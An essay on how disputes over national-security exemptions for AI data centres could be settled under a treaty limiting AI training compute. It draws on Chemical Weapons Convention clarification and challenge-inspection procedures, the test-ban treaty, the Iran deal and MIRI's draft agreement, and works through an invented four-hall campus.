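# Deciding disputes over national security exemptions for AI facilities under a treaty

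## The dispute, and the ways it could be decided

Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training takes place in data centres, on thousands of specialised chips, and a state that signed such a treaty would want some assurance that its rivals' data centres keep to the limit. The drafts therefore provide for inspectors, among other means. When a data centre also serves an army or an intelligence agency, its government may make a security designation, declaring all or part of the facility exempt from inspection, or from full access, on national security grounds. The inspected state is the one where the facility is located, even if no inspector ever gets in, and the requesting state is the one that doubts its compliance and asks for clarification or inspection. The two states disagree about whether the designation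 can keep inspectors out, and about who has the authority to decide.

The simplest reason for a designation is that the work really is secret. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can use AI models to sort intercepted messages, search satellite images and find weaknesses in software. An inspector who saw what data such a model takes in, or how much computing the agency buys, would learn something about the agency's targets and capacity, even if the model complied with the treaty.

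Even if a site holds little of military value, a government may fear that inspectors, some of whom may come from rival states, will steal its model weights or training methods. Weights are the numbers that training produces. At two bytes per number, a model with a trillion of them takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training methods are even easier to take, since an inspector can memorize them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing required for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. A stolen method can thus substitute for a large amount of hardware. The theft would also weaken the treaty, because a limit on computing is less effective when more people know how to reach the same capability with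 less computing.

The requesting state usually suspects that the inspected state is running a forbidden training job, or letting a company run one, and is using the designation as cover. Scher and colleagues expect such suspicion on both sides, with China and the United States each assuming that the other hides chips. They think large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, but may appear as governments come to see the strategic value of AI. Whatever the motive, an outside observer sees only a notice of designation and a closed facility. A government can also have both motives, protecting a real secret and hiding a violation at the same site.

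Private ownership makes the matter harder. Companies build most of the large AI data centres in the United States, and the armed forces buy from them. In 2025 the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A developer with such a contract might set aside one hall for secret work, cut it off from the ordinary network and staff it with people who hold security clearances, while using the other halls to answer customers' queries and train commercial models. The halls would still share a power line, a cooling plant, an outer fence and probably some engineers. If they use the same chips, the operator can also switch computing between secret and commercial work by changing cables and software. A government that wants to protect the secret hall has a real argument for exempting the whole site, because an inspector at the shared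 substation could work out how hard that hall is running. The same exemption could also help a developer hide a forbidden commercial run.

### Law and diplomacy in December 2026

No treaty in force in December 2026 lets international inspectors into an AI data centre. Existing AI laws exclude national security, though not all in the same way.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems on the market or in use in the Union. Article 2(3) exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of body does the work, so a private contractor gets the exemption on the same terms as a ministry. Because of the word "exclusively", a system that serves both an army and ordinary customers stays within the Act, as recital 24 confirms.

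The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a looser test. Under Article 3(2), a party does not have to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Matters of national defence fall outside the convention.

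At a site with one secret hall among commercial ones, a treaty that borrowed the Act's "exclusively" would exempt only the secret hall. If the treaty instead borrowed the convention's "related to", a government could argue that the commercial halls are exempt too, because they share staff and power with the secret one. Both texts exempt systems or activities and have no rule for buildings. Neither gives a rival state a way to test the claim by inspection, and the convention leaves its parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

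The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither has announced talks about inspecting each other's data centres. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a further exchange on risks and benefits in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House calls the exchange the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

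The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. AsiaOne puts the presidents' next meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

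These talks are still a long way from a treaty with inspectors. In The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text on the incident channel defines an "incident", and who would sit at each end of the line. Governments have yet to settle those points in public, and they are even further from agreeing on what counts as a secret data centre. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Evidence on how a dispute over a designation would go therefore has to come from treaties on other subjects and from drafts.

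### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the MIRI draft

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the closest working model. It has been in force since 1997, and its 193 member states have renounced developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. All the members meet in a yearly conference, which elects an Executive Council of 41 states from the world's regions for two-year terms. The council runs the treaty's affairs between conferences, and a Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors.

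Under the convention, a party that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not. The council can vote to stop such an inspection. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

Chemical plants pose some of the same problems as data centres. Many belong to private companies with trade secrets, some supply armies, and the Chemical Weapons Convention permits military uses of chemicals that do not depend on their toxic properties as a method of warfare. Its negotiators therefore had to provide for secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and a security designation for an AI facility raises mostly the same problem. The comparison is weaker for physical evidence, because chemical agents can leave residues in soil that a laboratory can detect long afterwards, while an operator can delete the logs and weight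 files from a finished training run or move them elsewhere.

The main AI draft considered here is the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They want to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which they think may take decades. The agreement's Executive Council would start with the United States and China as its members and could admit others. That membership reflects who has the chips, but it suits this kind of dispute badly, because while the council has only two members, nobody on it can break the tie when one accuses the other.

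The draft's central rule limits the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The ban is strict: Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the limit. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia) outside monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. A treaty with that rule would not allow an uninspected military facility above that size unless its negotiators wrote an exemption. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for their agreement does not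 yet exist. They accept the possibility of leaks because they think the alternative risks human extinction. A government that does not share that view has much less reason to open a military site to inspectors.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a separate draft that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer it only as an illustration. It copies its governing bodies from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but its council has 15 members, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and can approve a challenge inspection by majority vote.

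### Three questions in one dispute

A government that declares "this is a military site" and a rival that replies "you are training a forbidden model" have not contradicted each other. Both statements can be true. Disputes of this kind run together three questions:

- Is the designation genuine?
- Is forbidden activity taking place?
- How much access do inspectors need in order to tell?

Whether a designation is genuine depends on what the facility is for and who uses it. The evidence for this consists of contracts, clearances and security rules, and the inspected state holds nearly all of it. Even an authentic defence contract gives no information about the size of a training run, so inspectors need different evidence to tell whether forbidden activity is taking place. That depends on what the chips have computed, and the evidence is in operating logs, network traffic and power use.

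In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military compound in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The compound was a genuine military site, but its staff were also producing a weapon that the Soviet Union had renounced under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Proving that the site was military would not have settled whether it was producing anthrax weapons.

The AI drafts make the separation sharper because their limits depend on the scale of training, not its purpose. Under the definitions in If Anyone Builds It, AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. An army that trains a logistics model above the threshold breaks such a rule just as a company would, but running a finished model without changing its weights is not a training run.

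A bogus designation does not prove a violation either. A government might designate a site because a well-connected company wants to protect its trade secrets. Exposing this would give the requesting state good reason to distrust the government and press harder for an inspection, but it would not show that a forbidden run had taken place.

The more narrowly the parties define the question about activity, the less access inspectors need. To establish what a secret hall is for, inspectors must see almost everything in it. To establish only whether its chips have carried out more than 10^24 operations of training since a certain date, they may need just a few measurements and can report a yes or no. But the requesting state must trust those measurements, and the less inspectors see, the easier it is for the operator to fake what they do see. A genuine designation cannot excuse a forbidden run,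 but it gives the inspected state a fair claim to the least intrusive method that would detect one.

### The Kestrel case

An invented case shows how the questions differ. A private developer owns the Kestrel campus, which has four halls and 60,000 H100-equivalent chips. The developer uses the 12,000 chips in Hall 4 for defence work under a government contract, and the 48,000 in the other three halls for its ordinary business. The government has designated the whole campus under a treaty that allows security designations and sets a training threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A rival state also belongs to the treaty, and its readings of the campus's power use suggest one large training run.

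The rival's inference is reasonable but not conclusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute in step and pause together to exchange results, so the power load tends to stay high day and night, with brief dips across many chips at once. The load from answering customers' queries tends to follow the customers' waking hours. But an operator can also keep the load high around the clock by running a finished model on a huge batch of documents, and a reading for the whole campus does not show which halls are taking part.

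Simple arithmetic shows how little time a violation would take. If Anyone Builds It defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second. If N chips run at a fraction u of that speed, they reach the threshold after

t = 10^24 / (N × 9.9 × 10^14 × u) seconds.

With u at 0.4, a plausible rate for a large run, the whole campus would pass the threshold in just under 12 hours. Halls 1 to 3 together would take about 15 hours, and Hall 4 alone about two and a half days. Sixteen chips, the most the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, would take five years.

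One compromise is for the government to keep the designation for Hall 4 and lift it from the rest. Inspectors could then examine four fifths of the chips, and the weakest part of the designation would be gone. This would narrow the dispute but not end it, because Hall 4 could still break the limit over a long weekend. Inspectors could also check for fast data links between Hall 4 and its neighbours, which a run across all four halls would need and a properly isolated secret hall should not have. If they found any, they would have reason to doubt that the defence work is as separate as the government claims. If they found none, they could treat Hall 4 as a smaller problem of its own.

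At Kestrel, then, the designation is probably genuine for Hall 4 and doubtful for the other three halls. Nobody outside the campus knows whether a forbidden run is under way in any of them, and inspectors may well need different access in different halls. The two states could use the following procedures, roughly in this order.

| Procedure | Who decides | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The two states, sometimes with the council's help | Whether there is an innocent explanation that the requesting state accepts |
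| Request for a challenge inspection | The executive council, by vote | Whether inspectors go to the site |
| Managed access (partial access on negotiated terms) | Inspectors and the inspected state, on site | Whether forbidden activity is taking place, if the access is sufficient |
| Neutral technical panel (experts independent of both states) | The panel | A defined factual question, such as whether a run passed 10^24 FLOP |
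| Arbitration or a court | Arbitrators or judges | Whether the treaty permits the designation and the refusal of access |
| Remedies after a refusal | The treaty's governing bodies, or other states | What the refusal costs the inspected state |

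## Asking for clarification and presenting evidence

The rival state can start by asking Kestrel's government what caused the suspicious power readings. The first seven paragraphs of Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention set out a procedure for such questions, with deadlines for most of the early steps.

### From a direct question to a special conference

Paragraph 1 sets a general duty to consult, and under paragraph 2 one state can question another directly. The other must answer as soon as possible and within 10 days. It must give enough information to settle the doubt and explain how the information settles it, so a bare denial is not enough. The two states may also arrange an inspection between themselves. At Kestrel, the rival's engineers could visit Halls 1 to 3 under such an arrangement without a council vote or an international team.

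The requesting state can also go through the Executive Council. Under paragraph 3, it asks the council for help, and the council shares any relevant information it already has. Britain made such a request over reports that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, according to the UK government's *OPCW 107th Executive Council UK national statement*. Under paragraph 4, the council gets an answer from the state in question. It has 24 hours to forward the question through the Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat. The state then has 10 days to reply, and the council has another 24 hours to pass the reply on, so a full round takes up to 12 days.

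If the requesting state finds the reply inadequate, it can have the council ask again. This time the council may call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts, who examine the available information and write a factual report. Such a group is a possible model for a neutral technical panel. Neither the further reply nor the report has a deadline. If the requesting state is still dissatisfied, it can ask for a special session of the council, which may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate.

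If a state still has doubts 60 days after the request reached the council, it can seek a special session of the conference of all members, or do so earlier if it considers the matter urgent. Under Article VIII, a third of the members, currently 65 of 193, must support the session. The conference, too, can only recommend measures.

Paragraph 5 allows an accused state to ask the council to clear up a suspicion about its own conduct, so Kestrel's government could go to the council before its rival did. Its rival would still learn of the request, because under paragraph 6 the council tells all members about any request for clarification.

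A state may also skip all these steps and request a challenge inspection at once. Under paragraph 2, states should try clarification first "whenever possible", but they expressly keep the right to an inspection. The choice depends largely on how long the evidence will last. An operator can delete training logs in an afternoon. A question gives the operator days or weeks of warning, while a challenge inspection can give as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the border. On the other hand, a question takes little effort and may bring out an innocent explanation. Asking first also makes a later inspection request harder to dismiss as frivolous, one of the grounds on which the council can stop an inspection. An AI treaty could reduce the risk of asking first by requiring the state that receives a question to preserve its logs and weight files from that moment.

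### Shorter deadlines in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a request for clarification and 5 days to answer it. Scher and colleagues think that AI systems able to do AI research might produce a far superhuman successor within months or a few years. Anyone who expects this would consider a procedure dangerously slow if it can run for 60 days before a conference meets.

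Even 5 days is long enough for a training run well above the threshold. At the 40 per cent rate assumed earlier, the whole Kestrel campus could carry out about 2 × 10^25 operations in 10 days, or twenty times the threshold. It could reach ten times the threshold in 5 days and three times in 36 hours. The shorter deadline would not prevent a violation, but it would leave the operator less time to continue one, move chips or delete records.

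A deadline can also be too short. The government has to consult the developer and have security officials decide what it can release before it can answer a question about Hall 4. If it has only 5 days to do this, it may well give a standard denial. A treaty could set two deadlines, requiring meter readings for each hall within a day or two and the explanation later.

### The questions to Russia about Alexei Navalny

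Forty-five states used the direct route in October 2021, when they questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Navalny had fallen ill on a flight within Russia on 20 August 2020 and was treated in Omsk, then Berlin. German experts found a Novichok nerve agent, according to *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (Quinn, 2021). Laboratories of the OPCW, France and Sweden confirmed the finding from samples that an OPCW team had collected in Germany. On behalf of the 45 states, Bulgaria's delegate noted that the team had no mandate to establish who had administered the poison, how, or where it came from (OPCW, 2021).

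Britain submitted four questions for the group on 5 October. The arms control researchers Meier and Kelle (2021) describe them:

- What had Russia done about the incident in light of its treaty obligations?
- What had its investigations concluded?
- What did it intend to do next?
- How did its planned cooperation with the OPCW stand?

The last question concerned a technical visit. Russia had approached the OPCW about one in October 2020, but the two had failed to agree on terms.

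The 45 states treated Navalny's poisoning as a possible failure to enforce the convention in domestic law and did not ask Russia whether its agents had poisoned him. Meier and Kelle consider this the least confrontational approach available and a chance for Russia to save face. The Hill's *Putting chemical weapons questions to Russia backfired* (2021) called the states' questions weak and argued that they would not hold Russia to account.

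Russia responded after two days with 235 pages of correspondence, news articles and German parliamentary questions. In its covering note, OPCW's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021), it asked Germany, France and Sweden its own questions under the same paragraph and demanded answers by 16 October. According to Quinn, one question was why the laboratories were hiding the nerve agent's formula from Russian experts. Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021) reports that Germany said it had already given "fully sufficient information".

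In November, in a note circulated by the OPCW (2021), Russia complained that it had received no "reasonable responses". Two weeks later Britain told the members' yearly conference that Russia had "made no attempt to answer the four questions" (OPCW's *Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom* (2021)). Paragraph 2 names nobody to decide whether either side had answered properly.

The exchange put Russia's response on record but produced no agreed account of the poisoning. After Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024, the German Foreign Office published a joint statement that referred to the questions. Meier and Kelle pointed out in 2021 that the council route and a challenge inspection were still available. They also reported doubts that an inspection could expose illicit activity, and warned that Russia might threaten to leave the treaty.

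In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that a different toxin, epibatidine, had poisoned Navalny in prison. They submitted a request to the council under paragraph 4 on 5 March, and the council's chairperson forwarded it the same day, according to OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). Russia replied on 13 March (OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026)). France wrote to the council about the case again on 4 May (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026)), 60 days after the request, when the five states could have sought a special conference without pleading urgency. In late November Russia's representative was still dismissing what he called a smear campaign against his country as "absolutely groundless", according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has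 no basis*.

A case about Sudan has also gone no further than the council. In 2025, Mauritania, Chad and Benin used paragraph 4 to ask Sudan about the alleged use of chemical weapons in its civil war, and Sudan replied. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General said that his staff could not act there on their own initiative and that no state had sent a sufficiently substantiated request for further work.

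Russia responded within 10 days in both Navalny cases, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference. The wording of the questions probably matters more. The 45 states asked Russia to describe its own conduct and had few ways to check the answers. Kestrel's rival could ask for facts it can compare with its own readings, such as the hourly power use of each hall on the disputed dates, or the number of chips in the largest single job. The government could answer for Halls 1 to 3 without revealing anything about the defence work. If it invented figures, the rival might be able to contradict them with evidence it had not yet disclosed.

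### Drafting an inspection request

If the answers do not satisfy the rival, it can request an inspection. The required contents are in paragraph 4 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which is Part X of the convention's Verification Annex. Suppose that the Kestrel treaty copies these rules and sets its training threshold in Article 4. The rival's request could then look like this, with invented dates and readings:

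| Required item | Kestrel request |
|---|---|
| State to be inspected, and the host state if the site lies in another country | The state in which the campus lies; no separate host state |
| Point of entry | The international airport nearest the campus |
| Size and type of site | A data centre with four halls and about 60,000 H100-equivalent chips, including its substation and cooling plant |
| Treaty provision in question | Article 4, the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP |
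| Nature and circumstances of the suspected violation | One training run above the limit, in one or more halls, between 2 and 11 March |
| Information behind the concern | For those nine days the campus drew about 80 megawatts day and night, although its load usually falls by a third overnight. The whole load dipped briefly at regular intervals, as it does when thousands of chips train in step. The government's reply of 24 March blamed document processing but gave no figures for individual halls. |
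| Observer from the requesting state | A named engineer |

The nine days leave a wide margin for error. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed, a single training run that used a tenth of the campus's computing would still have passed the threshold.

The rival must also mark the site's boundary on a diagram, tied to a reference point whose coordinates are accurate to the nearest second if possible. The boundary must run at least 10 metres outside any building and not cut through an existing security fence. At Kestrel, the rival could draw it 10 metres outside the outer fence. The request should cover the whole campus, because the suspected run could have been in Hall 4. This holds even if Hall 4 has its own fence, which would let the rival leave it out and make a narrower request that other states might find easier to support. Managed access governs how much inspectors may see inside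 Hall 4.

The rival can withhold the location when it files the request, as long as the Director-General can give the location to the inspected state 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry. This leaves the operator less time to remove evidence.

The draft does not allege that the security designation is false, because Article 4 applies whatever the hall is for.

### Evidence and the protection of its sources

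Under Article IX, a requesting state must provide "all appropriate information" behind its concern. The word "appropriate" arguably allows it to hold some back, and it may need to, because the Director-General sends the request to the inspected state. If the best proof is an intercepted message or a spy's report, the inspected state will see it and try to find the source. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations. The Soviet Union then switched its diplomatic messages to ciphers that Britain could not break.

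Scher and colleagues propose combining several kinds of evidence to find hidden chips, including supply chain tracking, power monitoring, intelligence and whistleblowers. The same kinds of evidence could support a request for clarification about a hall at a known location, but they differ in how much they show and how easily they reveal their source.

| Evidence | What it can show about a secret hall | What it reveals about its origin |
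|---|---|---|
| Power data | How hard the hall is running, if someone measures it separately; with many readings a second, whether the chips work in step | Little, if the grid operator publishes the data; very frequent readings point to a hidden sensor or a breach of the utility's computers |
| Satellite images | The size of the building and its cooling plant, new fences and deliveries; in infrared, how much heat the coolers give off | Little, if a company sells the images; a spy satellite's image gives away how much detail the satellite can see |
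| Chip sales records | How many chips the operator has bought, and so how fast it could pass the threshold, but not where it installed them or how it uses them | The supplier or customs office that holds the records, and perhaps the person who copied them |
| Whistleblowers | What the chips computed, when, and on whose orders | Often the person's identity, because few people have clearance to enter the hall |

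A whistleblower could come closest to settling whether a run broke the limit. A common rule of thumb puts the computing used in training at

C ≈ 6 × W × D,

where W is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. An engineer who knew that a model had 200 billion weights and had trained on a trillion tokens could report a run of about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the threshold. But the engineer might be mistaken, hold a grudge or work for another government, and the council cannot question someone whose name it does not know.

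The most convincing details are often the ones that expose the source. In August 2019 President Trump published a sharp photograph of an Iranian launch site after a rocket had exploded there, and amateur satellite watchers soon worked out which American spy satellite had taken it. In the Kestrel request, the brief dips in the load are the risky detail. The rival could learn from public grid data that the load stayed high overnight, but it needs many readings a second to see the dips. Once the operator reads about them, it will look for the sensor. If the rival leaves the dips out, the request describes only a high, steady load, which document processing would explain just as well.

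States that don't disclose their sources also give the accused state an argument. In the epibatidine case, Russia's representative complained that the five governments had not explained where they got the samples from Navalny's body or how these reached Western laboratories. He suggested that someone could have added the toxin in the meantime, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*. He also objected to accusations "based on allegedly classified information" (TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*). Whatever the merits of his suggestion, other states cannot easily rule out tampering unless they know who held the samples and when.

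To protect a secret source, the requesting state can use it to find other evidence that it can publish. If an engineer in Hall 4 reports that a run began on 2 March, the state can buy commercial infrared images from that week and cite those instead. This is safer for the engineer, but the published case is weaker than the state's actual case because the images show only that the hall was hot.

A government can also show its evidence to a limited audience. In February 1993 the United States let the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, show its board satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea maintained that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, but after seeing the photographs in a closed session, the board backed the agency's demand to inspect both. Fear of exposing sources is one explanation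 for the lack of challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and closed briefings might ease that fear. They would not help on the MIRI draft's original two-member council, where the accused state would be the only other member.

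## Council votes on whether an inspection goes ahead

After Kestrel's rival requests an inspection, the treaty's executive council may be able to block it. Under a stopping vote, the inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. Under an approval vote, it goes ahead only if enough members vote for it. Members who abstain or stay away therefore help the requesting state under a stopping vote and the inspected state under an approval vote. Many governments would rather not take sides in a dispute between two powerful states, so the choice of rule could easily decide the outcome.

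### The stopping vote in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Paragraph 17 of *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the council 12 hours from receiving the request to do so, by a three-quarter majority of all its members. The council may stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision. Preparations continue in the meantime, because under paragraph 16 the council's deliberations must not delay the inspection.

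Three quarters of 41 is 30.75, so it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection. The number of members who can keep it alive by declining to vote against it is

K = V − 30,

where V is the number of members entitled to vote. If neither disputing state sits on the council, K is 11. It falls to 10 if one of them does and to 9 if both do. These members do not have to agree with the request, or even turn up.

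This assumes that "all its members" still means 41 when two of them cannot vote. If the council counted only the other 39, it would need 30 votes to stop the inspection, and 10 members could prevent that by withholding their votes. The wording favours counting all 41, but no request has ever tested this.

Western states hold ten of the council's seats. If the requesting state held one of them and the inspected state held a seat from another region, the other nine Western members could by themselves prevent the council from blocking the request. The deadline also makes blocking harder, because delegates usually need instructions from their capitals and 31 governments would have to agree within half a day.

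None of the three grounds for stopping an inspection covers secrecy, so Kestrel's government could not properly ask the council to stop the inspection on the ground that Hall 4 does defence work. Its right to protect the hall applies once inspectors are on site. The convention does not define "frivolous" or "abusive", but a request that cites nine days of power readings and an incomplete reply from the government would be hard to call frivolous. A request about how the army uses a finished model might well be beyond the scope of the Kestrel treaty, which limits only training. Article IX names nobody to review the council's decision, so members could still vote for political reasons and cite one of the permitted grounds, but it would take 31 of them to stop an inspection this way.

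When the council reviews the inspectors' final report, it also considers whether the requesting state abused its right to an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must consider whether that state should pay any of the resulting costs. Article IX names no other specific penalty for abuse.

### The approval vote in the nuclear test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions. Its Executive Council must decide on an inspection request within 96 hours, and an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour (Article IV, reproduced in Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2019). The disputing states may join the discussion but cannot vote.

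An inspection would need 30 votes, so 22 of the council's 51 members could block it by not voting for it. If one disputing state had a seat, 21 would be enough, and if both did, 20. Most of the council's decisions of substance need more votes, a two-thirds majority of 34. In the text published by CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force, North America and Western Europe have ten seats, Latin America and the Caribbean nine, and Eastern Europe seven. A requesting state that won over all 26 of these members would still need four votes from other regions.

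Once an inspection has begun, the default is reversed, and it continues unless a majority of all members votes to end it. The inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the council then has 72 hours to vote. Members can therefore prevent an inspection from starting by staying neutral, but cannot end one that way. Drilling, which is more intrusive, needs separate approval by a majority of all members.

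The treaty also has stricter penalties for abuse than the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations and suspend that state's right to request inspections or to serve on the council. A request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on technical information that a state has gathered consistently with international law. A whistleblower's account alone would not be enough. Kestrel's rival could use infrared satellite images, but it would have more trouble using readings from a sensor it had hidden on the campus.

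The procedure gives the inspected state a lot of warning. It learns of the request within six hours and has up to 72 hours to explain itself, and the inspectors may arrive as late as the sixth day. This warning does limited harm after an underground explosion, because radioactive gases can seep out of the ground for weeks. But the operator at Kestrel could delete its records long before the vote.

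Nobody has used these rules, because the treaty is not in force. It takes effect only after all 44 states listed in one of its annexes ratify it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

### The approval vote in the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, took effect and limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency could ask to visit places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites. The deal barred requests aimed at interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities, but it did not exempt military sites.

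If Iran objected, the dispute could last up to 24 days:

1. Iran and the agency had 14 days from the request for access to agree on a way to resolve the agency's concerns.
2. If they failed, a Joint Commission had up to 7 more days to advise on what Iran must do.
3. Iran then had 3 days to do it.

*Annex IV*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the commission's rules. The eight participants were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the European Union, Russia and China. Each had one vote, and the commission could decide an access dispute by consensus or by five votes in favour. It had no quorum requirement. Iran could therefore vote on its own case, but it could not block access alone.

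*Verification Under the Iran Deal*, by the American advocacy group NIAC, points out that the United States and the Europeans had a 5–3 majority on the commission if they voted together. It calls the commission's decisions binding, but Carnegie Endowment (2015) notes that the deal itself uses the softer word "advise". Either way, Iran was supposed to carry out the advice within three days.

The majority was narrow, and the United States left the deal in May 2018. The table assumes that Iran always votes against access. "Western participants" means the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, except in the last column, which excludes the United States.

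| Coalition in favour of access | Votes before May 2018 | Votes after May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All Western participants | 5, enough | 4, too few |
| All Western participants, with Russia or China | 6, enough | 5, enough |
| All but one Western participant, with Russia or China | 5, enough | 4, too few |
| All but one Western participant, with Russia and China | 6, enough | 5, enough |
| All but two Western participants, with Russia and China | 5, enough | 4, too few |

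Before the United States withdrew, Russia and China could block inspectors' access to Iranian sites only if at least one Western participant also declined to support it. Afterwards they no longer needed a Western participant, because access still required five votes. A simple majority of the seven remaining participants would have been four, which the Europeans could have reached on their own. An AI treaty that requires a fixed number of votes runs the same risk if a member leaves.

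The commission is not known to have voted on access, but its work was confidential by default, so outsiders cannot be sure. When Iran kept inspectors out of two sites in 2020, the agency relied on its own inspection agreements with Iran and on pressure from its board. The inspectors got in about seven months after their first request.

The 24 days were controversial from the start. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections JCPOA Provisions for IAEA Access to Suspicious Sites* contrasts them with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that the earlier outline of the deal seemed to promise. The deal's defenders replied that traces of uranium would survive a clean-up, which is a fair answer for work with nuclear material but not for deleted computer files.

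A different vote, with the opposite default, helped end the Iran nuclear deal. UN sanctions would return 30 days after a participant complained of serious non-performance, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto, because no resolution was needed to bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. Only four of the council's 15 members voted to continue the relief that September, and the sanctions returned. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise their return.

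The resolution that endorsed the deal was due to expire ten years after Adoption Day, according to the text in Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolutions*. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, dates Adoption Day to 18 October 2015. On 18 October 2025, Iran declared that the deal's restrictions no longer applied.

### Two versions of the draft AI agreement

The MIRI draft requires the consensus of the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. On the original two-member council, the accused state can therefore block an inspection by refusing its consent. Neither Article III, on the council, nor Article X, on challenge inspections, bars a state from voting on its own case. The council may delegate powers to the agreement's technical body, but each council member can veto that body's decisions, so an accused member could still block the inspection.

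Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its voting rule to require consensus. They call challenge inspections a "critical function" of the agreement, and they expect the United States and China each to run their own verification effort alongside the international one. The consensus rule could work against a smaller state with no protector on the council, but it fails in a dispute between the United States and China, the dispute most likely to wreck the agreement.

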